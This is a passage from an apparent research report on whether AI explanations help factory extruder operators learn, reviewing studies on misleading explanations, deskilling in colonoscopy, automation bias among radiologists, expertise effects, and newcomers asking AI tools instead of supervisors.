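| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
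| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged 69%, slightly above the programmers who had no AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. Explanations may not account for all of this large difference, because Shen and Tamkin did not assign anyone to a group. People who ask about concepts may be more curious, or may understand programming better to begin with. Some groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

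Asking for an explanation was not enough to score well. Of the 25 AI users with recordings, 21 asked for one at least once, including some who later handed all the work to the assistant. The high scorers used the answers to write the code themselves or to make sure they understood what the assistant had written.

Programmers without AI also made more mistakes, typically three, compared with one for those with AI. Several of these mistakes came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and fixing them probably taught people what they were later quizzed on. An extruder operator could also learn from mistakes, but one mistake may produce a batch of scrap instead of an error message. A simulator, or a run with cheap material, would let newcomers make some mistakes without that cost.

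### True of the model, false of the machine

An operator can read an explanation carefully, remember it and be worse off, because it describes the software's calculation and not the extruder. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, describe the two most popular ways to calculate feature importance, LIME and SHAP. Both report how much each input moved the prediction away from the average:

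*prediction = average prediction + contribution of input 1 + … + contribution of input n*

Even if a balcony contributes $500 to the model's predicted price for a flat, an owner who adds one cannot necessarily charge $500 more. Flats with balconies may also be newer, so part of the $500 may reflect their age.

In a plant, operators' own habits can produce the same confusion. Suppose hotter plastic flows more easily, so that ten more degrees in zone three lower the pressure by 6 bar whatever the material. Recycled material is stiffer than the standard kind, and experienced operators therefore always run zone three hotter for it. These are the true pressures:

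| Material | Zone three at 190 degrees | Zone three at 200 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 180 bar (usual setting) | 174 bar (never tried) |
| Recycled | 200 bar (never tried) | 194 bar (usual setting) |

The plant's records contain only the two usual settings. If nobody recorded the material, software trained on these records will learn that pressure is 14 bar higher when zone three is ten degrees hotter. If the records contain equal numbers of the two jobs, the software's average prediction is 187 bar. For a recycled job it predicts 194 bar and reports that zone three's temperature raised the prediction by 7 bar.

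That explanation describes the model accurately, and the prediction is correct. But a newcomer will probably take the explanation to mean that heat raises the pressure. The next time the pressure is too high with recycled material, they cool zone three to 190 degrees. The software predicts 180 bar, but the pressure rises to 200.

A more readable model would not prevent this. An if-then rule of the kind planned for REHAU could give zone three a coefficient of +1.4 bar per degree, when the machine's real response is −0.6. Similar past cases would show the same misleading pattern unless the screen also showed the material. The plant has to record the material, or vary the heat while keeping everything else the same, before the software can estimate the true effect. Until then, a process engineer should check any explanation that newcomers might take as causal.

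### What wrong explanations leave behind

*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the AI's advice was always right but some of its explanations were wrong. The 160 participants sorted photographs of buildings into three architectural styles: Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. They classified six buildings alone, then 12 with or without AI, then six new ones alone. At the end they described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions for accuracy.

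GPT-4o generated the explanations. The wrong ones gave the correct style but justified it with features of another style. These features were visible in the photograph, so participants could not detect the mistake by checking whether they were there.

| | Alone, before | With or without AI | Alone, after | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 51.7% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
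| Advice with right explanations | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice with wrong explanations | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The researchers expected people who had read wrong explanations to do worse afterwards. Their final score was nine points lower than that of people who had read right ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. There is clearer evidence of false knowledge in the descriptions, where people with wrong explanations described the styles significantly less accurately than people who had seen advice alone. They could still name many styles correctly while giving bad reasons. Similarly, an operator might know that recycled material needs a hotter zone three but be wrong about why, and would probably manage until a job depended on the reason.

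Spitzer and colleagues also report that scores fell more steeply in the AI groups once the AI was gone, and treat this as a sign that knowledge suffered. But the fall from 86.0% to 63.3% mostly reflects the loss of advice that was always right. These participants still scored 11 points higher than in their earlier unaided attempts, while those who never had AI got slightly worse.

This is one of the few experiments with a group that received advice alone, so it shows what explanations added. The group given correct explanations had the best final score, but it had also started out ahead. Both it and the group without explanations improved by just under 14 points. People apparently learned to recognise the styles from correctly labelled photographs, with or without explanations. A newcomer at the extruder might likewise learn which settings go with which material by confirming them every day.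 Explanations would then matter mainly for what cannot be learned this way, such as what to do when the usual settings fail.

People who know little about a subject may be especially vulnerable to wrong explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites an experiment in which incorrect explanations made people, particularly non-experts, less accurate at identifying birds with AI help. However, the experiment measured decisions made with the AI, so the explanations may have changed how much people relied on it without changing what they knew about birds.

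### Beliefs that resist

Operators usually have prior beliefs that can limit what they learn from an explanation. Bauer and colleagues measured participants' beliefs and decisions in two experiments. In the first, 607 laypeople played an investment game in which one player decides whether to entrust money to another. In the second, 153 people from the property industry estimated the listing prices of real flats in Germany. Participants worked without AI, with its predictions alone, or with its predictions and a breakdown of how much each input contributed to them.

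Explanations changed how much weight people gave to each piece of information and led them to revise their beliefs about which features matter, for instance how much a balcony adds to the price. People more readily accepted explanations that matched their beliefs than ones that contradicted them, a tendency known as confirmation bias. Bauer and colleagues warn that misconceptions can therefore persist and even accumulate.

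This makes it harder for a plant to correct its operators' misconceptions. An operator convinced that high pressure always comes from a fast screw will remember the days when the software named the screw as the cause and may dismiss the days when it named the heating. Operators also easily learn a false lesson if it sounds like common sense. A newcomer has little reason to question "more heat, more pressure", for example, because it fits what everyone knows about pressure cookers.

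Experts in the property business were also affected, so experience alone does not protect people. But in neither task could people experiment on a machine. An operator who doubts an explanation can change the temperature slightly, keep everything else constant and watch the pressure gauge. If the pressure moves in the opposite direction to the one the explanation implied, that result is harder to dismiss than a bar chart.

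### New cases, and the following month

Most of these experiments tested people on cases they had not seen before. Gajos and Mamykina used new meals, Buçinca and colleagues used new characters, and Spitzer and colleagues used new buildings. These cases closely resembled the old ones. An operator faces a harder test when a new material behaves unlike any other, or when a sensor fails and the usual signs are missing.

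Operators may also apply a lesson too widely. The extruder's response is strongly non-linear, so a rule that each extra turn per minute adds 2 bar may hold only between 40 and 50 turns. A newcomer who remembers the 2 bar but forgets the range may predict the wrong pressure at 60. Bauer and colleagues found that people applied what they had learned from explanations to related decisions in which the AI played no part. In their hypothetical example, a loan officer whose software predicts creditworthiness partly from how people charge their phones starts to judge a daughter's new boyfriend by how he charges his. *(Tho)roughly Explained*, a summary of the project by the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, warns that applying lessons this way could in an extreme case encourage discrimination.

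There is much less evidence on whether people remember what they learned. The meal, exercise, architecture and programming experiments all tested people during the same session in which they used the AI. That session lasted a median of six minutes in Gajos and Mamykina's first experiment and about an hour on average in Shen and Tamkin's. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), an experiment on classifying images, explanations considerably improved people's performance while they had them but did not notably improve their longer-term knowledge. The form of the explanation made little or no difference.

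Kieras and Bovair taught people how a control panel worked and did find benefits a week later. But their participants had studied the explanation for its own sake and passed a quiz on it, which operators running a production line are not normally asked to do.

None of these experiments used plant operators. Operators might learn more than online participants because they see hundreds of recommendations for the same machine and have a reason to care about the result, or they might learn less if they stop reading the explanations after the first week. A plant could test this by giving some new operators recommendations with explanations and others the same recommendations without them. After a month, with the software switched off, both groups would predict how the pressure responds to changes they had not yet seen.

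### Losing skill

Operators who rely on the software may lose a skill, or never acquire it if they are new. The best-known recent evidence of loss comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the tool was on, so the same doctors continued to do some examinations without it.

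The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648 (a drop of 6.0 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

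Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge many limits. The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool. The patients also changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been busier, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. The centres with the highest detection rates saw the largest drops, which can happen by chance after an unusually good period.

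Another of their figures is hard to explain as a simple loss of skill. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Skill could also have fallen so far that the AI only partly made up for it, but three months is a short time to lose a skill practised for an average of 27 years. If the tool did cause the drop, a lapse of attention seems more likely. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less motivated and less focused when they work without the AI. Lost attention should be easier to restore than lost knowledge, though a missed growth is equally serious in either case.

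Other evidence on colonoscopy suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results a reassuring signal about AI-assisted examinations.

A case in accounting looks more like a true loss of knowledge. Buçinca and colleagues cite research by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues on a firm whose accountants had used a system for managing fixed assets for years. When the firm discontinued the system, it became clear that the accountants' skills had deteriorated. Operators at a plant could lose their skills in the same way without anyone noticing, because those who confirm good settings every day produce good edge band whether or not they could still choose the settings themselves. Occasional shifts without recommendations would reveal the problem before a breakdown does and give operators some practice.

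Explanations might slow such a loss by reminding operators of the reasons for each setting, but the Polish study did not test this, because its tool marked suspicious spots without giving reasons. Budzyń and colleagues list explainable AI and cognitive forcing among the remedies researchers should test.

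## Inexperienced and experienced operators

An experienced operator who is losing skill may need only a reminder of why zone three runs hot with recycled material, whereas a newcomer has never known the reason. Heider and colleagues consider explanations especially important for newcomers, but operators need some prior knowledge to check a stated reason, and they can learn from it only what they do not already know.

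Suppose 50 facts about the extruder are enough to explain every recommendation, each explanation states one of them, and all 50 come up equally often. A newcomer who knows 10 of the facts can check 20% of the explanations and learn from the other 80%. An operator who knows 45 can check 90% and learn from the other 10%.

Real explanations usually contain several statements, and a newcomer may be able to check only some of them. For example, a newcomer might be able to check the temperature in zone three but have to trust that colder plastic raises the pressure. The claim that explanations matter most to inexperienced operators is therefore stronger for learning than for trust calibration.

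### What a newcomer gains from checking

In the earlier example of a plausibility check, the system was right in 80 of 100 cases, and the operator found the explanation plausible for 90% of right recommendations and 30% of wrong ones. A newcomer might find it plausible for the same share of right recommendations but for 80% of wrong ones. The table compares the two operators, assuming a choice between two options.

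| In 100 recommendations | Experienced operator | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Right and plausible | 72 | 72 |
| Wrong but plausible | 6 | 16 |
| Right but implausible | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong and implausible | 14 | 4 |
| Chance that plausible advice is right | 92% | 82% |
| Chance that implausible advice is right | 36% | 67% |
| Correct decisions if the operator accepts everything | 80 | 80 |
| Correct decisions if the operator rejects implausible advice | 86 | 76 |

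Advice that looks implausible to a newcomer is still right two-thirds of the time, so the newcomer should accept it anyway, and the check should never change the decision. A newcomer who rejects implausible advice turns down eight good recommendations to catch four bad ones. With a system this reliable, rejecting implausible advice improves results only if fewer than 60% of the wrong recommendations look plausible.

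If a newcomer working alone finds good extruder settings in only 40% of jobs, being able to spot bad explanations as well as an experienced operator would help them little. The advice they distrusted would be right 36% of the time, so using their own settings instead would be only slightly better.

The newcomer's doubts are more useful if a colleague can act on them. A colleague who checks the 12 recommendations the newcomer finds implausible will find four errors, compared with an average of 2.4 in 12 picked at random. But the other 16 errors will still get through.

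Newcomers who cannot recognise bad explanations may also learn false things from them. If every wrong recommendation came with a false explanation, 18% of the explanations the newcomer found plausible would be false, compared with 8% for the experienced operator.

### Arrows on X-rays

The best evidence that explanations help less expert people more comes from medicine. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared 106 radiologists with 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have relatively little formal training in reading them. The participants, from the US and Canada, each diagnosed eight patients online using written findings and a suggested diagnosis. For half of the patients, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area the suggestion was based on.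 About half of the participants believed the advice came from an AI, and the others believed it came from a radiologist. The researchers had prepared all of the advice, and all of it was correct.

In the six cases that the researchers could analyse, arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among non-radiologists and 3.4 among radiologists, but only the increase among non-radiologists was statistically significant. Non-radiologists who had arrows and thought the advice came from an AI were right 86.8% of the time, almost as often as radiologists who had no arrows and thought the advice came from a colleague (88.0%).

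The gap between 5.7 and 3.4 points is small, and the researchers' main analysis did not test whether it could be due to chance. Radiologists also had less room to improve, and in the hardest case the arrows seemed to help them a lot too.

More importantly, the advice was always correct, so doctors could score well by agreeing with it. If the arrows had made non-radiologists more willing to accept any diagnosis, right or wrong, the results would have looked the same. Gaube and colleagues believe their participants would have accepted wrong advice as well, since doctors in an earlier study with the same cases often did.

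### When the advice is wrong

The effect of experience is much clearer when some of the advice is wrong. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what the radiologists thought was an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
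|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists' experience hardly mattered when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong more than half the time. A plant with reliable software could similarly see good results from new operators and not notice how little they know.

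The software could also display a heatmap, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The heatmap did not prevent these mistakes, but the experiment cannot show whether it made them more or less common, because no group worked without it. The result for very experienced radiologists is also imprecise, as there were only five of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the tool was simulated, so the figures may not apply to software in everyday use.

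Two studies from 2025 found a similar pattern. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI sometimes marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, where there was none. On those scans, inexperienced readers saw nothing suspicious in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

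The other study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested radiography students and more experienced participants, who made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's verdict and a heatmap. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.0 points among students and 13.4 points among all participants. Wrong feedback lowered it by 9.6 points among students and 4.8 points overall. The overall figure includes the students, so the others must have lost less than 4.8 points. The students therefore gained about as much as the others from correct feedback but lost more from wrong feedback, which is consistent with the newcomer calculation.

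Sometimes people know enough to spot an error but follow the advice anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes trainee radiologists who saw wrong AI estimates while reading breast images. In 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly, they still changed their plan for the patient to follow the AI. They made a wrong classification but chose the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations. A trainee operator might likewise read the pressure correctly and still confirm a change that the reading does not justify.

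None of these people ran a machine. Newcomers who can test a small change on the extruder may find some errors they could not have recognised in advance.

### Bird experts and misleading photographs

Unlike the medical experiments, *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) varied whether the explanation itself was right. The 136 participants identified birds. A short test divided them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. For each of 12 birds, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and an explanation, and then answered again. The AI identified six of the birds correctly.

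Half of the participants saw the three photographs ranked as most similar in the AI's data as an explanation. Sometimes all three showed the species that the AI had named, and in other cases at least two showed a different species. The AI's answer could be right or wrong in either case.

| | Wrong first answers corrected when the AI was right | Right first answers kept when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
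| Non-experts, matching photographs | 91% | 4% |
| Non-experts, mismatched photographs | 65% | 6% |
| Experts, matching photographs | 56% | 29% |
| Experts, mismatched photographs | 40% | 57% |

Non-experts almost always gave up a right answer when the AI contradicted it, whatever the photographs showed. Mismatched photographs made them more hesitant only when the AI was right, so their hesitation did harm. (The figures of 4% and 6% probably rest on few cases, because non-experts seldom had a right first answer to defend.)

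Experts kept about twice as many right answers when the photographs did not match the AI's answer as when they did. They may have noticed the contradiction. But in about 60% of the cases where the AI's answer was wrong and the photographs did not match it, the photographs matched the bird that participants were trying to identify, and so supported the expert's correct first answer.

Experts were more reluctant to follow the AI, but the table does not show that they were more selective. With matching photographs, they gave up 71% of their right answers when the AI was wrong and only 56% of their wrong answers when it was right. These percentages come from different birds, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that experts could tell when the AI was right and they were wrong. Their reluctance did little harm with an AI that was wrong half the time. With software that is right in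 95% of jobs, the same reluctance could lead plant operators to reject many good recommendations.

The other participants read short descriptions, such as "a yellow belly black stripes on its breast". Here too, experts kept far more of their right answers (40 to 49%) than non-experts (0 to 5%). The correctness of the description made no significant difference to this, and using "definitely" or "might be" in the text had no detectable effect on either group. Everyone saw some explanation, so the experiment does not show whether either group would have done better without one.

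Experts differ from non-experts in more than knowledge, for instance in confidence or interest, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) partly avoids this problem by varying the material. Its 96 participants judged an AI that read handwritten digits, either familiar ones or those of Kannada, a script from southern India. The explanations were examples of similar digits. Unfamiliar digits greatly changed how long people took and how correct and helpful they found the explanations of right and wrong answers. An operator with 20 years' experience may be similarly unfamiliar with material from a new supplier.

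### Why experts may need better reasons

Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, reached almost the opposite conclusion to Heider and colleagues. They built a system that gave chess advice, observed in an online experiment whether people followed it, and surveyed the participants. People who knew more about chess trusted the system less. Bayer and colleagues conclude that explanations may be overrated for users with little expertise but are vital for those with a lot.

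These studies examined trust and reliance, so they do not contradict the claim that newcomers learn from explanations. Experts' lower trust does not prove that explanations would raise it. It also does not prove that their trust is too low, since experts often have good reason to resist the AI's advice.

Suppose an expert chooses correctly between two options in 90 of 100 jobs, the software does so in 80, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 26 jobs. The expert will be right in 18 of these and the software in eight. Without further evidence, the expert should keep their own answer whenever the two disagree.

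An explanation can change this only if it is at least 2.25 times (18/8) as likely to convince the expert when the software is right as when it is wrong. If it convinces the expert in 90% of the disagreements where the software is right and 30% of those where it is wrong, the expert gains about seven correct decisions and loses about five, for a total of roughly 92. If the rates are 90% and 80%, the expert gains about seven and loses about 14, and would have done better to ignore the software.

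By contrast, a newcomer who is right in only 60 of 100 jobs will disagree with the software in 44 jobs, and the software will be right in 32 of those 44. The newcomer should therefore normally follow it, with or without an explanation. In this sense, Bayer and colleagues are right that explanations matter less to beginners' decisions.

Beginners do not always take full advantage of good advice. In *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap* (2025), tournament chess players evaluated positions from past games and could revise their answers after seeing those of a stronger or weaker player. The stronger players' answers could have narrowed the gap between weak and strong participants, but they did not. The advisers were people, so weaker players may react differently to AI advice.

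The REHAU interviews also suggest that experienced operators need explanations mainly when they disagree with the software. All four main interviewees thought that people with substantial experience would find some recommendations obvious and need no explanation. The same operator could therefore fit both the prediction that experienced people would ignore the system and the prediction that they would want more depth. Such an operator might ignore a three-sentence explanation but take records of 20 similar runs seriously.

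Experts can also learn from a model. Interviewee A, the process engineer, said that a model might find relationships that people had not known about or could not quantify. C, who ran the data lab, wanted process engineers involved early to help keep the model from treating correlations as causes. This would also help newcomers, because they are the least able to recognise a false lesson about heat and pressure.

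### Can explanations hinder skilled operators?

Research on instruction has found that guidance that helps beginners can stop helping people who know more, and can even hinder them. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. In experiments by Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller in the 1990s, inexperienced electrical trainees learned better from circuit diagrams with explanatory text built in. As they gained experience, they did better with the diagrams alone.

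The usual explanation is that people can keep only a few new things in mind at once, and guidance helps beginners organise them. More experienced people have already organised this knowledge, so they use attention to read the guidance and match it to what they know.

The effect probably applies to some parts of an explanation but not others. An experienced extruder operator already knows that colder plastic is stiffer and gains nothing from reading it again. But they cannot know in advance the details that change from case to case, for example that zone three has cooled to 184 degrees or that the software based its advice on only two earlier runs.

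The experiments with professionals have not shown a reversal. Arrows did not make the radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' study less accurate, and heatmaps clearly helped the experienced workers at Siemens. But these were weak tests for a reversal, because arrows and heatmaps take only a moment to look at and do not teach general principles. The research on instruction also measured learning, whereas an operator has to make an immediate decision.

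A skilled operator can skip an explanation, which limits the harm. Even so, reading 30 explanations a shift at 20 seconds each takes ten minutes. An operator who finds nothing new in most of them may stop reading and miss the one that mentions a faulty sensor.

### Attitude and years of service

Interviewees A and B thought that operators differ from one another more than people in any other role, and that attitude matters more than experience. Gaube and colleagues' results partly support the second view. Doctors rated the advice 0.13 points higher on a seven-point scale for each additional point of positive attitude to AI. Their professional experience, which ranged from six months to 45 years, made no significant difference.

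Specialist training predicted whether doctors made the right diagnosis, but attitude and years of experience did not. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.2 times as high for radiologists as for the other doctors, after adjustment for attitude, years of experience and several other factors. Doctors who said they knew more about AI also did better.

This suggests that attitude affects whether people welcome advice, while relevant knowledge affects what they can do with it. The evidence is limited because the advice was always right and the researchers measured attitude with only three statements, such as "AI is dangerous to society". Interviewees A and B may have meant something else, such as an operator's curiosity about the machine.

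Operators' attitudes to AI can come from experience with older systems. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study on mammography, a senior radiologist told the researchers that many colleagues had had bad experiences with older computer aids and might therefore distrust AI. Similarly, if a plant's earlier system gave too many false alarms, its longest-serving operators could be the most sceptical of a new one. Their distrust might be justified for the old system but not for the new one.

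Years of service are also a crude measure of knowledge. Someone who has run the same standard material for 15 years may know less about recycled plastic than a colleague who has worked with it for two. To find out who can check the software's advice, a plant should test operators' knowledge of each material separately.

### Explanations for different levels of experience

A display could give newcomers some of the knowledge they need to check advice, as the picture of a faultless circuit board did in the Siemens experiment. An extruder display could show the current temperature next to the normal range for the material. A newcomer could then see that zone three was unusually cold without having to remember the normal range.

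People who know little about a subject can also notice contradictions within a display. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes research showing that most people who see a flawed explanation for a correct decision try to reconcile the two. They are more likely to question the AI if its visual and written explanations conflict. For example, if zone three has cooled according to the text but the chart beside it shows a steady temperature, a newcomer has good reason to call someone.

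When neither kind of check is possible, a warning about the software's known weaknesses is probably more useful to a newcomer than the reasons for a particular recommendation. A newcomer can follow a warning such as "Wrong in 45% of jobs with this material, so ask before confirming" without making any judgement about extrusion. The software can give its reasons once the job is running.

The system could show experienced operators the facts of the case first and let them open similar past runs when they disagree with its advice. It could stop showing general lessons once an operator correctly predicts the effect of a change in, say, nine jobs out of ten, and show them again when a new material arrives.

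Interviewee A thought such personalisation might suit individual operators but would make work much more complicated for the team leaders and process engineers who come to help. If every operator's screen looks different, the helper first has to work out what the operator has seen. A plant could reduce this problem by keeping the layout the same for everyone and varying only which parts are open at the start. The team leader could then open the rest and read the same explanation as the operator.

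## Asking the system in place of a supervisor

Team leaders usually look at an operator's screen because the operator has called for help. Heider and colleagues expect explanations to reduce how often newcomers make these calls. If the calls do drop, a team leader can't tell from that alone whether newcomers understand the machine better or are only asking the software instead.

### How help works on a shift

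*Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (Kernan Freire, He and colleagues, 2024) describes the official procedure at two European detergent factories, where two operators typically run each line. The operators first try to solve a problem themselves. If that fails, they can call an expert operator from another line, the shift leader or technical services. On the extruder, a newcomer would ask the operator at the next machine, then the team leader, then a process engineer, who may be at home if it is night.

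This system loses knowledge. One manager at the detergent factories said that a few hours a week went on problems someone had already solved. An operator estimated that one team on one line lost about half an hour a day.

This may be partly because asking is unpleasant. It interrupts a colleague and reveals that the person asking doesn't know. Fiona Lee, who studied help-seeking in organisations in the 1990s, argued that a request for help implies incompetence and dependence. Newcomers need help most often, while their colleagues are still forming an opinion of them. They may also be too pessimistic about getting it. In experiments from 2008, Francis Flynn and Vanessa Lake found that people underestimate how likely others are to agree to a direct request for help. If an extruder operator puts off a call for ten minutes, the line may produce scrap the whole time.

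A system answers at once and has no opinion of the person asking, so it avoids both problems. It also suits busy team leaders. *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025) quotes a manager who built an AI tool to comment on drafts. The manager asks staff to use it before submitting work for review, which saves the manager a lot of time.

However, questions to a system are private only if nobody reads the log. At the detergent factories, one operator refused to take part in the project because cameras tracked people's positions, and someone covered a camera with a sticker. A newcomer who suspects that the team leader receives a list of their questions may be as hesitant to ask the system as to ask the team leader directly.

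### Customer-support agents with suggested replies

The best evidence on newcomers who can turn to software comes from customer service. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023, final version 2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. Mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave 1,636 of them a tool that suggested replies during the chat and linked to relevant technical documents. The tool was based on an early OpenAI GPT language model. Its developer had trained it on past chats and marked those of top agents so that it would learn their methods. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average followed 38% of them.

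| Agents | Change in problems solved per hour |
|---|---|
| All | +0.30 (15%) |
| Least skilled fifth | +0.5 (36%) |
| Most skilled fifth | No increase |
| Less than a month in the job | +0.7 |
| More than a year in the job | No effect |

Agents who had the tool from their first day solved about 2.5 problems an hour after two months. Agents who never had it took eight to ten months to reach that rate. Among the most skilled agents, customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these agents had little to learn from the tool, since it was trained on the work of people like them, and that it may have distracted them or tempted them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one.

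Managers decided who got the tool and when, so agents with and without it may have differed in other ways. To account for this, the researchers compared changes in each agent's results with changes in other agents' results over the same period. A small randomised pilot gave similar results, although the researchers could identify only the 22 agents who had received the tool and not the original control group.

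The study also recorded how often customers asked to speak to a manager. They did so in about 6% of chats before the tool arrived, and the rate then fell by almost a quarter, or about 15 fewer requests per 1,000 chats. Because the requests came from customers, the drop does not show that agents needed their supervisors less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the requests as a sign of how competent an agent seemed. They had no data on how often a manager took over a chat, and they do not report how often agents asked a manager for advice.

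### What agents could do when the tool failed

The tool sometimes stopped making suggestions for a few minutes or hours, which gave a rare chance to see whether people in a real job had learned anything from it. During outages about a month after agents got the tool, they took nearly as long over each chat as they had before getting it. After three months, they were faster during outages than they had been before they had the tool.

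The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. Those who often ignored them were no faster during outages, even after months with the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that agents learned by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacted. But the agents who followed suggestions may have been keener to learn in the first place.

The size of the effect is uncertain. During outages, chats were 15 to 25% shorter than before, compared with 10 to 15% shorter when the tool worked. Agents are unlikely to be faster without help than with it, so the chats during outages were probably different, perhaps easier. The researchers also knew only how long these chats lasted, not whether the agent had solved the problem. An outage of a few hours is weak evidence of what agents would remember after a month without the tool.

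Even so, the result is evidence against complete dependence, and it comes from months of paid work, whereas most experiments on learning from AI last a single session. It isn't evidence that explanations help, because the tool suggested what to write without giving reasons, although the linked documents may have supplied some. Agents apparently learned from good examples and quick feedback, much as people in an earlier experiment learned architectural styles from correctly labelled photographs. Some of what they learned may have been phrasing, since their English also became more fluent, whereas a newcomer to the extruder would have to learn how the machine behaves.

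The tool shortened chats by about 15% for the kinds of problem an agent had met least often and by 10% for those they had met most often. The unfamiliar problems are roughly the ones a newcomer would otherwise call someone about. But the tool made no suggestion when it had too little data on a situation, so agents then had to manage alone.

In a newer experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, AI assistance helped customer-service agents identify problems sooner and finish chats faster, and customers gave better ratings (*Generative AI in Action*, 2026). Top-performing agents, however, lost time because the tool disrupted their way of working. Customers were also just as likely to come back within three days, so the faster service had not solved more of their underlying problems. If newcomers on an extruder call for help less often, a plant should therefore check whether the same faults return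 on the next shift.

### Assistants on the factory floor

Kernan Freire and colleagues tested four assistants at the detergent factories over two years. The first was a researcher acting as a voice assistant, and the last was a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, a 2022 language model that newer ones have long surpassed. Operators could describe a problem to the chatbot, which answered from the factory's documents and colleagues' reports of earlier problems. It kept the two sources separate and let operators open the original text. After solving a new problem, an operator could submit a report on its cause and remedy. The software checked the report's logic, and an authorised employee had to approve it before others could see it.

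The third assistant was more like the system planned for REHAU. It recommended running the line faster or slower and gave a reason, for instance that the last canister weighed more than the minimum and the line was running below the highest speed recorded for that product. The researchers do not report whether these reasons improved anyone's decisions.

The researchers collected 251 comments giving the opinions of 40 operators, managers and technicians. Six operators and some members of a focus group thought that newcomers would benefit most from the assistant. One operator expected training to take less time, while another thought it would take just as long but that new operators would become more independent. A manager worried that the assistant might be slower and less thorough than the expert staff on site. Another manager pointed out that operators would waste time if they searched for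 a solution that nobody had recorded.

Kernan Freire and colleagues accept that asking an expert with the right knowledge is probably better when one is available, but the hours lost on old problems suggest that often none was. They propose making the assistant the first step in the official procedure, before an operator calls a colleague.

Most participants in the later trials used an assistant for only 15 to 30 minutes, some without a researcher present. Their comments are good evidence of what they hoped for and feared, but not of whether operators would still consult the assistant, or call their shift leader less, after six months.

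### Engineers who ask the AI first

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at the company, which develops the Claude models, and interviews with 53 of them. Claude had become the first place people took questions they used to ask colleagues. One employee said that 80 to 90% of their questions now went to Claude. Another depended on their team 80% less but still considered the remaining 20% crucial.

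The first employee also asked far more questions than before, so these percentages do not mean that colleagues hear 80% fewer questions. Someone who used to ask colleagues ten questions a day and now asks 20 in total, 85% of them to the AI, still asks colleagues three. About half of those interviewed said the way they worked with their team had not changed.

Some engineers were relieved that they no longer had to feel bad about taking up a colleague's time, as research on help-seeking would predict. Others missed the contact. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. Several engineers worried about what they no longer picked up by accident. Someone who spends an afternoon hunting for a fault reads a lot of unrelated material and comes away understanding the whole system better.

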